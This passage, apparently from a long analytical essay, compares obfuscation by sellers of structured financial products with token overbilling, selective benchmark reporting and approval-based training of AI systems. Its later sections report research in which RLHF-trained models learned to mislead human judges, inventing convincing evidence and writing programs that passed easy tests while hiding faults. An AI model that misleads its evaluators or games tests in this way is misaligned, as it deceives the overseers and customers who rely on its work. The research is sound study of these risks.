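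The Norwegian regulation imposes duties of disclosure and conduct but contains no outright prohibition, although Célérier and Vallée call it a ban. Dunkley, in *Bridging troubled waters*, reports that the regulator's guidelines treated products combining debt and derivatives as unsuitable for retail clients, which amounts to nearly a ban. The threat of enforcement was also credible, since three investment firms lost their licences in the first half of 2008 for recommending inappropriate and overly complex savings products, according to Kredittilsynet's *Annual Report 2008* (2009).

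This makes it hard to treat the episode as a test of disclosure. A bank whose product compared well with a deposit should have welcomed the new first page, just as Grossman's seller of a full box is glad to state the number of apples. The exit of so many banks therefore suggests that their products compared badly, but they may have left simply because selling to households had become a legal risk, regardless of what was on the first page.

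The market was also already shrinking. Savers' holdings had fallen to 39 billion kroner by November 2007, and in early 2008 volumes in Sweden, which did not have the Norwegian rules, fell by the most in five years. But falling markets don't explain why six issuers withdrew within the same two weeks.

Whatever their reasons, the banks withdrew the plain guaranteed products along with the rest. If the Swedish estimates are right, some cautious Norwegian households lost a useful product.

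### Counting clauses in France and Belgium

In October 2010 the French markets regulator limited the payoff formula of a structured product to three features, but only if the saver's capital was at risk. Belgium's regulator, the FSMA, went further in August 2011, when Belgians held about 85 billion euros of these products. Its *Moratorium on the distribution of particularly complex structured products* (2011) called on banks and insurers to stop selling retail investors products that failed any of four tests.

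1. Savers must be able to follow the underlying asset in the press or online. If the bank picks its own basket of shares, the basket needs at least 16.
2. The product may not use a fixed return for part of its term as a teaser. It may not expose the saver to a fall in the underlying asset without at least an equal share in a rise, or let a tiny movement decide a large payment. The seller may not describe capital protection as such if it depends on a condition.
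3. The formula may contain at most three mechanisms.
4. Marketing must disclose all costs, and the seller must publish the product's market value at least every quarter.

For the fourth test, the FSMA recommended stating costs as the markup, which is the difference between the product's price and the value of its components. Buyers of Jayanne 4 did not see that product's markup.

The table applies the two rules to formulas from earlier sections. It uses Célérier and Vallée's count of features, which may differ from the regulators' counts, and leaves out the fourth Belgian test because that test depends on the marketing.

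| Product | French limit | First three Belgian tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unigarant | Exempt, as capital is guaranteed | Passes |
| Typical Swedish guaranteed product | Passes with two features | Passes |
| Jayanne 4 | Exempt, as capital is guaranteed | Probably fails: fixed early credits, then all-or-nothing ones |
| Fixeo | Passes with three features | Fails: the loss begins abruptly at 60 per cent |

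The French rule would have stopped none of the four, not even Fixeo, with its abrupt loss. The average European product had only 2.5 features, so a limit of three could affect only a minority of products. A bank that wants a fourth feature can also avoid the rule by adding a capital guarantee.

The Belgian tests do better because the second concerns how a clause affects the saver. They would have stopped Fixeo and probably Jayanne 4, but not the Swedish product. It guaranteed 100 kronor of the 111 that a saver paid, just above the 90 per cent that the FSMA required of anything sold as partly protected. The tests also covered guaranteed products, which mattered because most structured products in Belgium had capital protection, as Benedict Peeters of the research firm Finvex points out in *Belgium's moratorium on retail structured products dissected*.

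The FSMA's counting rule exempted minimum returns, periodic locking-in of gains, and averages, because the FSMA assumed that these have real value for the customer. Averaging reduces the effect of a bad final day, but it also shrinks the gain from a steady rise, as in Jayanne 4. A Belgian bank could add an averaging clause without it counting toward the limit of three mechanisms. Only the markup would show whether the saver got something in return.

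### What Belgian sellers tried next

Almost all Belgian financial institutions signed up in 2011, according to Febelfin, the country's banking federation. Under the theory, a seller that profits from confusion should refuse, but these firms were under pressure to join. A 2010 law had allowed the FSMA to ban or restrict retail products, so a bank that stayed out could expect binding rules later. The FSMA also published a list of the firms that had joined, and removal from it was the only penalty for breaking the promise.

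The FSMA says in its *Introductory Brochure* that the moratorium has substantially reduced complexity. The regulator is judging its own measure, but it did bar 46 products in 2014, according to SRP's *Belgium's watchdog banned 46 products in 2014 under moratorium*, and 20 in 2018. In 2019 it examined 35 products with new features and rejected ten, the fewest since the moratorium began, SRP reports.

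The falling numbers could mean that banks had accepted the limits, or that they had learned to design products that only just met them. The rejections in 2020 suggest the second. SRP reports that the FSMA rejected 12 of 38 products with new features that year, often because of proprietary indices. A bank or its partner designs such an index, with its own rules for choosing and weighting shares. A note that pays "the rise in the index" then looks as simple as Unigarant, because the complexity has moved from the formula into the index. The FSMA could see this and refuse the product, but a rule that only counted clauses would have allowed it.

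In GlobalCapital's *SFOA*, the Brussels lawyer Tom Van Dyck complains that Belgian investors lost access to certain products on their own exchange but could still buy them on exchanges abroad. He adds that guidance might vary between issuers, and that the moratorium removed the regulator's incentive to write final legal rules. The last complaint has held up well, since the FSMA meant the moratorium to last only until it had drawn up new rules but was still applying it a decade later.

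These figures don't show whether savers paid less. Belgian banks changed what they sold, but simple products can also carry large markups.

### Mexico's single fee index

Mexican workers choose among private pension funds, which used to charge one fee on contributions and another on the balance. Which fund was cheapest for a worker depended on how much she had saved and was paying in. The government combined the fees into one published index to make the funds easier to compare.

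Workers started to respond to the fee index. But Duarte and Hastings found in a 2012 study that the funds then raised the fees that counted less in the index, as Gu and Wenzel recount.

Suppose the index assumes a worker with a balance of 10,000 pesos who contributes 2,000 a year. A fund that charges 1 per cent of the balance and 5 per cent of contributions would cost her 200. If the fund raises the balance fee to 1.6 per cent and cuts the contribution fee to 1 per cent, its index falls to 180 and it looks 10 per cent cheaper. But a customer with a balance of 30,000 and the same contributions would then pay 500 instead of 400.

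Unlike the expensive firms in Carlin's model, the Mexican funds wanted workers to compare them, using the one number workers had learned to look at. This is more like the way sellers use headline rates on European structured products. It is a problem for any single figure that combines several charges, because no set of weights fits every customer.

Mexico's 2008 reform abolished fees on contributions and left only the fee on balances, according to CEFP, a research centre of the Mexican Congress. It also required publication of each fund's return over the past 36 months after fees. With only one fee left, a fund could no longer look cheaper by shifting charges from one fee to another.

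The average fee on balances fell from 1.929 per cent in 2008 to 0.808 per cent in 2021, according to CEFP. Easier comparison probably explains only part of the fall. The regulator has to approve each fund's fee, and a fund whose proposal it rejects must charge the market average. Growing balances also spread the funds' fixed costs over more money.

A 2020 pension reform then tied fees to those in Chile, Colombia and the United States, where fees averaged 0.57 per cent in 2021. The Mexican average was 0.538 per cent in 2026, and the regulator credits the reform for lower fees, according to *La CONSAR reafirma su compromiso de resguardar el patrimonio pensionario* (2026), a bulletin from Mexico's institute of public accountants (IMCP). On the 9 trillion pesos now in the system, the fall in fees since 2021 is worth about 24 billion pesos a year. Because the Mexican fee is so close to the foreign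 benchmark, it looks more like the result of a price limit than of workers shopping around.

### Fees that move into the formula

A disclosure rule can backfire if it covers only some of what the buyer pays. From 2007 the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive required distributors to disclose their commercial and management fees, but not the markup built into a structured product. Célérier and Vallée suggest that this may have given banks more reason to hide their profit in the product's payoff formula.

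By their estimates, savers paid about 0.64 per cent a year in disclosed fees and 0.76 per cent in markup. A bank could cut the disclosed fee to 0.34 per cent and recover the difference by giving the saver a slightly smaller share of the index's rise. The saver would still pay 1.4 per cent a year, but the product would appear to cost about half as much as before.

Célérier and Vallée's data cannot show whether banks did this. There is nothing to compare the directive's effect with, because it came into force almost simultaneously across countries and types of investment, just as the financial crisis was beginning. The products they priced all date from 2009 and 2010, after the directive took effect. The idea is a plausible conjecture, and it fits their finding that markups rose with complexity while disclosed fees did not.

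The same directive introduced checks on whether complex products suited the customer. Most structured products were exempt because they took the legal form of regulated investment funds, which the directive classed as "non-complex". A fund with a formula like Jayanne 4's could therefore count as simple. The directive's successor ended this exemption by classing structured products as complex.

Since 2018, EU law has also required a key information document for packaged retail investments. The document can be at most three pages long and must include a risk score from one to seven, several return scenarios, and the total cost. For a structured product, that cost includes the gap between the price and the estimated fair value, so sellers should no longer be able to hide a fee in the payoff formula.

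This improves on the 2007 rule, because a single cost figure should help savers just as a single price helped the buyers in Beckett's laboratory experiment. But the seller calculates the fair value with its own model, and the saver can't check it. SRP reported in 2021 that the Belgian regulator had found shortcomings in these documents too.

The document must also warn, where it applies, that the product is "not simple and may be difficult to understand". This warning is probably the weakest part. Structured notes carry it as a class, so a saver will generally find it on both a plain note and one like Fixeo. That means it can't help her choose the better of the two, though it can persuade her to keep her money on deposit. A uniform warning may also encourage people to give up comparing, as confused buyers do in Chioveanu's account.

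### The EU's retail investment reform

In May 2023 the European Commission proposed a wider reform, the Retail Investment Strategy. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on it in December 2025. Its new duties do not yet bind banks as of late 2026, because the agreement allows a transition of more than a year after formal adoption. The agreement does not include a general ban on the commissions that seem to have steered American buyers towards the worse of two otherwise identical notes.

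Its main new feature is a value-for-money test. A firm that designs a product will have to compare the product's costs and performance with those of similar products, and may not offer it to retail investors if it can't justify the costs. This makes the seller, who has the figures, responsible for the comparison instead of the saver. The weak point is likely to be the definition of "similar products". A bank with an unusual formula has few products to compare it with, so such a rule could reward unusual clauses unless supervisors define the groups broadly.

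The measures that changed sellers' conduct all took a choice away from them. Norwegian banks stopped selling, Belgian banks gave up certain designs because a regulator looked at each new one, and Mexican funds lost one type of fee and then much of their freedom to set the other. When sellers only had to keep a count under a limit or publish a number, they could often comply by moving the complexity or the charge somewhere the rule didn't cover. The Mexican index is the best evidence of this, since the funds' fees changed in response to it. For the French limit and the 2007 directive, the case rests on what the rules allowed banks to do, not on records of banks doing it.

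## Firms that sell AI systems and AI work

A company that sells AI could game a single published number, as the Mexican pension funds did, because its customers compare prices per unit of text and have to trust its count of the units. In the financial cases, complexity raises a seller's profits if offers are hard to check, if buyers who don't check them can't rank them, and if the seller's margin grows as a result. AI services seem to meet the first condition and often the second. The third is harder to establish because AI companies rarely publish what an answer costs them to produce. Most research on the subject is about what sellers could gain, and only a little is about what they have done.

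### Billing by the token

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. There is often more than one way to split a text into tokens, and only the seller knows how its model did it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the answer "Damascus". If the model produced it as "Dam" and "ascus", the honest charge is for two tokens, but the seller could report the same word as "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four.

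Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. Suppose an honest seller charges $10 per million tokens, and a rival with the same model charges $5 but reports twice as many tokens per answer. The rival earns as much per answer and, like the Mexican funds, gains when customers compare the wrong number, because those who compare advertised prices will choose it.

Artola Velasco and colleagues also consider a seller who must publish the probability that its model gave to each token, so that absurd ways of splitting a word would stand out. They prove that the longest split that still looks plausible is too hard to compute in general, but a dishonest seller can overcharge without finding it. In their tests on one small model, a simple shortcut raised the bill by up to 11.2 per cent when the model could choose very unlikely tokens, and by up to 0.28 per cent under a tighter limit.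 The shortcut worked only at settings that make a model's output unusually random, so publishing the probabilities would help a good deal.

Their own remedy is to charge by the character. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a seller would gain by reporting the more expensive one, so every split must cost the same. One possible split is into single characters, so the price of a text must be the sum of the prices of its characters, which any customer can count. The seller's margin would then vary from answer to answer, because its costs depend on tokens, but it could set the price to keep the same average margin.

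However, customers can't count tokens that the seller hides. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sellers often charge for all of it but show only a summary. According to *CoIn* (2025), these hidden tokens often account for most of the cost. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a seller can inflate such a bill by overstating the token count or by padding the reasoning with text that adds nothing to the answer.

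Sellers also have legitimate reasons to hide a model's reasoning. Competitors could use it to train similar models, and it may reveal private information or help people get around the model's safeguards.

Researchers have proposed several audits that would leave the reasoning hidden. In CoIn, an outside auditor checks a coded record of the hidden text and tests whether samples of it are relevant to the answer. This method detected inflated counts up to 94.7 per cent of the time. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) uses the question and answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical test that gathers evidence over many answers, for auditors who can obtain the model's token probabilities. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes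 that no audit can guarantee an honest count while its evidence comes from the seller. The EU's information document for structured products has the same weakness, because it also relies on information from the seller.

A seller who counts tokens honestly may still use too many. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller who can run a model with little or much reasoning and charges 25 per cent above cost. The customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

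| | Little reasoning | Much reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Cost to the seller | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Seller's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| Customer's gain after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 |

The seller's only rival could offer the customer a gain of at most about 38 cents, so she stays with the seller in both cases. The seller therefore chooses a lot of reasoning, which quadruples its profit and halves her gain. In experiments with openly available models, such choices wasted up to 19 per cent of the value the market could have created.

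The customer in the example knows the price and accuracy of every offer, so this isn't obfuscation. The seller profits because its rival is worse. A customer who couldn't tell what the extra reasoning was worth would presumably be even easier to overcharge.

### What resellers have charged

The documented cases involve third-party services that resell access to other companies' models, often at a discount. They provide no evidence about billing by the companies that make the models.

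Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent identical requests to 20 resellers and to the official services for two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, but three resellers counted more than 4,400. Altogether, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 tokens too many.

Wu and colleagues could check charges against account balances at six resellers, all of which charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported. One of the six was among the five with the large surpluses, so its customers paid for the extra tokens, and checking only the price per token would not have revealed this.

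The cause is still unknown. A reseller would produce a fixed surplus like this if it added the same long instruction to every request or if it altered its accounts. The largest surplus came from a service that seems to wrap requests in instructions for a coding program. Three resellers reported slightly fewer tokens than the official service on some requests, which looks more like careless counting than a plan to overcharge. The sample was also not random.

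The five resellers with large surpluses also gave less accurate answers than the official service, for at least one model, in both rounds of testing. Price was only a rough guide to quality. In the first round, seven of the ten discount resellers gave measurably different answers from the official service, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

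In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for services that lengthen their answers to increase the bill. Their test sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with an added request that encourages a longer answer. A service that already lengthens its answers has less room to lengthen them further, so its second answer exceeds the first by less than expected. The test flagged seven of 15 resellers.

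Six of the seven flagged services only just reached the threshold, and Chen and colleagues accept that the result does not prove deliberate inflation. They set the threshold using open models, but every flagged service advertised a recent OpenAI model, which may respond differently to a request for length. The test did not flag other resellers that advertised the same models, which counts against that explanation.

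### AI buyers and complicated prices

AI might also help buyers. In Kalayci's experiment, complexity no longer raised prices when the buyer was a computer that made no mistakes. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, asks what happens when the buyer is a language model that makes mistakes.

Two simulated sellers offer subscriptions with a monthly charge, a usage charge, a free allowance and a conditional credit. Each seller chooses one of three markups and one of three ways to word the same terms. The buyer is Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In the calculator version, the model turns each contract into a formula, and an ordinary program calculates the totals and picks the better offer. In the disclosure version, the model receives both correct totals and chooses an offer itself.

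| | Calculator | Disclosed totals |
|---|---|---|
| Best choices | 84.00% | 68.57% |
| Buyer's average gain, all offers equally likely | 31.43 | 26.47 |
| Buyer's average gain, sellers acting in their own interest | 32.92 | 53.06 |

The calculator looks better until sellers can respond to it. Ning did not observe real sellers, but calculated which combinations of markup and wording would leave neither seller with a reason to change. Sellers facing the calculator added a markup of 4 a month, and those facing disclosed totals added none. (They still made a profit, because the basic charges could exceed their costs.)

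The calculator's remaining mistakes seem to occur where sellers can profit from them. If the rival adds 4 a month and uses the moderately complicated wording, a seller facing the calculator earns 28.23 by doing the same, but only 17.73 with the same markup and plain wording, and 20.40 with the same wording and no markup. In one case the true totals were 166.80 and 288, but the model's formulas left out some charges and gave 129 and 162. The program made no mistake in comparing these totals, but because they were wrong, it chose the worse offer.

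With disclosed totals, the buyer's average gain was 20.14 higher than with the calculator. About 14.5 of this came from sellers' profits. When Ning redrew the scenarios at random and solved the market again each time, disclosure's advantage ranged from −13.32 to 33.77, so the calculator may be better. A narrower test applied the same seller strategies to 16 new scenarios. Disclosure's advantage there was 25.51, with a range from 10.69 to 42.08, but sellers could have gained by changing their strategies in those scenarios.

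The comparison also strongly favored disclosure, because Ning supplied correct totals for free. If somebody had to spend 20 units per decision to verify them, disclosure would lose its advantage. No trusted party can yet supply such a total for hidden reasoning tokens.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A customer who can't judge a model's answers may go by its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. According to earlier research that *GardenBench* (2026) reviews, companies that sell models often choose which of their own results to publish, and outside researchers have reported lower scores than some of those companies did.

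On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57 per cent of the time. Some of the gain could come from picking a better version and some from luck in the voting.

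Issuers of mortgage securities could shop for ratings in the same way.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) also reports two real cases, both at second hand. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and kept this secret until it announced its o3 model with a high score on the test. Its promise not to train the model on the benchmark was only verbal. The secrecy hid from readers a reason to question the score, though it doesn't show that the score was wrong.

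*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for the pattern statistically. It compared how capable models appear on benchmarks that leading companies publicise with how capable they appear on others, and found no significant sign that developers had tuned their models to the publicised benchmarks or reported scores strategically. The comparison might miss a company that reports only its own best results, because one company's announcement is enough to put a benchmark in the publicised group for every model.

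Gaps in reporting can also be innocent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found wide differences in how developers report tests of their models' chemical and biological knowledge, but suggested that some developers may have left out examples for fear of revealing something dangerous.

None of these studies measured whether flattering scores let a company charge more. A business can try two models on a week of its own work, but an investor can't try out an eight-year fund before buying it. Benchmarks are probably most misleading when customers can't judge a model's answers even after seeing them.

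### Work that takes longer to check than to produce

AI has made long reports and large pieces of software very cheap to produce, but the person who receives them may still have to read them line by line to find out whether they are correct.

Length can hide mistakes. Suppose a report makes ten claims, two of them wrong, and the customer has time to check five at random. She will miss both errors about 22 per cent of the time. If the seller adds 30 correct but unnecessary claims, she will miss both about 76 per cent of the time. A seller paid by the token would also earn more from the longer report. This is a prediction about incentives, but a seller could pad reports without intending to, since training on human approval might also push a model to write longer ones.

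The best evidence on people's capacity to check work comes from software. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

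Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Some of that increase would have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of their co-workers in the same month. Their preferred estimate was that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at about 14 and 18 per cent, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

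The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
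| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo (reverts) was flat or slightly lower. This may mean that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary and that automated tools replaced it well enough.

The figures can't establish that. A steady merge rate is weak evidence once reviewers approve more changes without comment, because changes are then easier to merge. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after merging, but somebody has to notice a fault first. Reverts per developer rose by about 40 per cent at the April 2026 level of AI use, and the share of changes reverted fell only because the total number of changes rose faster. Neither measure detects hidden faults or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues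 conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and the data support little more than that. To learn more, the company could have given experienced reviewers a random sample of merged changes and plenty of time to examine them.

Other studies of code review have mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that AI agents' changes merged faster on average than human ones, perhaps because they were smaller in scope, and that they mostly drew more comments too. But at He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in the open-source projects it examined closed without explicit review.

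*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

Nobody in these studies appears to have made code hard to review on purpose. The software company asked for volume and got it, and many of its developers must have found the tools useful. The seller of the tools still gained, because the company paid for tokens whether or not anyone checked the resulting code. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Part of the increase came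 from developers adopting a tool that was new in July, and higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean a higher margin.

### Reasons to make work easy to check

AI companies sell to many of the same customers every day, which gives them a stronger reason than a bank has to protect their reputation. A business can compare its monthly bill with the work done, and can often switch to another model quickly. These pressures should limit crude overcharging. They do less to prevent errors that take years to come to light, or never do, because customers can't penalize a company for errors they don't know about.

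Liability could help with those errors, because a seller who has to pay for the damage would gain by making them easy for the customer to find early. But a contract can also make the customer responsible for reviewing everything, which leaves the seller little reason to care how long the review takes.

In 2024 Saig and colleagues proposed contracts that pay for results, to deal with sellers who secretly run a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. Artola Velasco and colleagues treat this problem as separate from false token counts. Suppose a good model costs the seller $3 per task and passes the customer's check 90 per cent of the time, while a cheap one costs $1 and passes half the time. At a fixed price per task, the seller earns $2 more by using the cheap model. If the customer pays only for work that passes, at $5 per success both models earn the seller $1.50 per task on average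 (90 per cent of $5 minus $3, and 50 per cent of $5 minus $1). Above $5, the good model earns more.

The contract depends on how reliably the customer can check the work. If an unreliable check passes the good model 80 per cent of the time and the cheap one 60 per cent, the customer has to pay $10 per success to make the good model worthwhile for the seller. The seller's profit then rises from $1.50 to $5 per task for the same work. A seller with any influence over how hard its work is to check would still gain by making it harder, as long as the customer kept paying enough to get the good model.

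*Test-Time Compute Games* proposes an auction in which sellers bid a price and an expected quality, and the winner's payment depends on how much more value it offers than the runner-up. This removes the reward for wasteful reasoning, but it guarantees the customer only as much value as her second-best option. The auction also needs a reliable measure of quality, which is easier to obtain for a mathematics problem than for a market report.

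Sellers might also compete to be easy to check. A company could charge by the visible character, show its reasoning, or deliver software in small changes with tests the customer can run. Large business customers could help sustain a common format, like the one in Gaudeul and Sugden's model, by refusing bills they can't verify. They would first have to count their checking time as part of the price. The company that He and colleagues studied set its target in merged pull requests, so it would have given a tool little credit for producing code that took half as long to review.

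## AI systems trained on human approval

Training an AI model can also fail to reward work that is easy to check. The developer may want clear and correct answers, but training that rewards answers people approve of also rewards whatever stops people from noticing mistakes.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Since asking people about every answer would cost too much, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the original model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

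Training on human approval makes the mistakes that raters catch rarer, but it rewards a mistake they miss as much as a correct answer. A style that makes mistakes harder to spot can therefore become more common even though nobody asked for it, much as a bank that keeps offering whatever sells can end up with confusing products.

### When elaboration wins approval

In a hypothetical example, raters shown plain answers approve 95 per cent of the correct ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Elaborate answers are harder to follow, so raters approve 90 per cent of the correct ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones.

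| Answers that are correct | Approval, plain | Approval, elaborate | Errors among approved answers, plain | Errors among approved answers, elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 74% | 12% | 27% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 5% | 12% |
| 95% | 91% | 88% | 1% | 3% |

Elaboration costs correct answers 5 points of approval and gains wrong ones 30. If *q* is the share of answers that are correct, elaboration raises approval when

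30 × (1 − *q*) > 5 × *q*,

which means when *q* is below about 86 per cent. Training would therefore favour elaborate answers on hard questions and plain ones on easy questions.

A model that is right 60 per cent of the time gains nine points of approval by elaborating. To gain as much with plain answers, it would have to be right 72 per cent of the time. On hard questions, training can probably change a model's style more easily than it can raise its accuracy by 12 points.

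When AI systems are trained on human approval, the weaker competitor gains from confusion, as high-priced firms do in Carlin's model. But Carlin's firms choose their complexity, while an AI system's complexity is selected during training.

Suspicious raters would weaken the incentive. If they approved only 30 per cent of wrong elaborate answers but still approved 90 per cent of correct ones, the cutoff would fall from 86 to 67 per cent.

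### Raters and long answers

Length is the easiest kind of elaboration to measure. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that, in one set of human preferences, the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected averaged 940, a difference of less than 2 per cent. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight preference for length in the data.

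People may prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information, so this preference alone doesn't show that raters are making mistakes. Medical questions are a better test because researchers can score the answers separately for safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer and tended to score lower on the criteria most important for safety.

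Replacing human raters with AI ones does not remove the preference for longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had AI models rank medical answers, then compared the ranks each model gave to different answers to the same question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, and in some longer conversations the difference was about three places. Some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank.

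An explanation can also lead people to approve a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw AI answers, exactly half of which were correct. They accepted more answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. The study measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, as do the last two columns of the table above. False trust was highest when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when people saw the answer's merits and flaws together.

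Developers can correct a preference for length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics answers, which researchers can lengthen or shorten without making them wrong. An older reward model favoured the wordy versions, but some of the best current ones penalise them. So training on approval does not always produce longer answers.

Correcting for length has drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made rewards depend less on length, but predicted people's preferences less well and failed more than twice as often on questions where people wanted a longer answer. Its main argument is that correcting one bias redirects training pressure towards others, such as a preference for answers that flatter the rater. The Belgian banks responded to a narrow rule in much the same way when they moved complexity from the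 formula into the index.

### Approval without correctness

A preference for length is only indirect evidence that training hides errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge a model's answers from before and after training.

In one task, the model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. 35 experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, the model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge them and could run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

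Wen and colleagues trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and once with a reward model built for this task. For programs, they automatically rewarded any that passed the two easiest tests, because the students typically wrote only two or three simple tests themselves.

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task reward | Programs |
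|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. Less effort by the student judges doesn't explain the results either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests.

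After training, the story model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Faulty programs had fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure. In one case, the later program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set, compared with 58 per cent for the earlier program.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is widely cited, but its story experiment has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model received no story at all. Under these conditions, a model can earn approval only by being persuasive, not by being right.

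Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using the full stories and a newer model that was allowed to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text.

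*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team, who say they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long source. That is a reasonable defence of hiding it from the reward model, since many raters lack the time, but it doesn't justify hiding it from the model that had to answer the question.

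Nobody repeated the human study, so it is unknown whether people would accept more of the wrong answers that remain after the corrected training. For now, the story result supports the narrower claim that approval training favours persuasion when raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

The programming result is stronger. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect. They also found that each program was limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

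No person or reward model read the programs' code during training, so training could not have favoured tangled code for confusing readers. It could only favour programs that passed the easy tests, including programs with faults those tests didn't cover. The hidden faults are therefore good evidence for selection, while the poor readability was probably a side effect.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general theory. They say optimising for approval has misled people in real products, but that those products learned from users' reactions rather than from paid raters.

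### Training for correctness alone

Rewarding only correct answers would remove the incentive to hide mistakes, but it can still make a model's work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, using a program that graded only the final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its written solutions grew longer, partly because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were mostly unintelligible.

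People had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They reliably judged the original model's solutions, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in its training, especially for problems the model often got wrong. The complexity was a by-product of pursuing something else, as Hardie and MacKenzie argue it was in CDOs.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often than the wrong answers of models trained on approval. The two findings are compatible because a solution can become hard to follow without making a wrong answer persuasive.

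To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues added a checker, a much smaller model that learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They gave the large model one of two roles for each problem. They rewarded it most for correct solutions that convinced the checker in the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that convinced the checker in the "sneaky" role. After each round they trained a new checker on solutions from both roles and started again.

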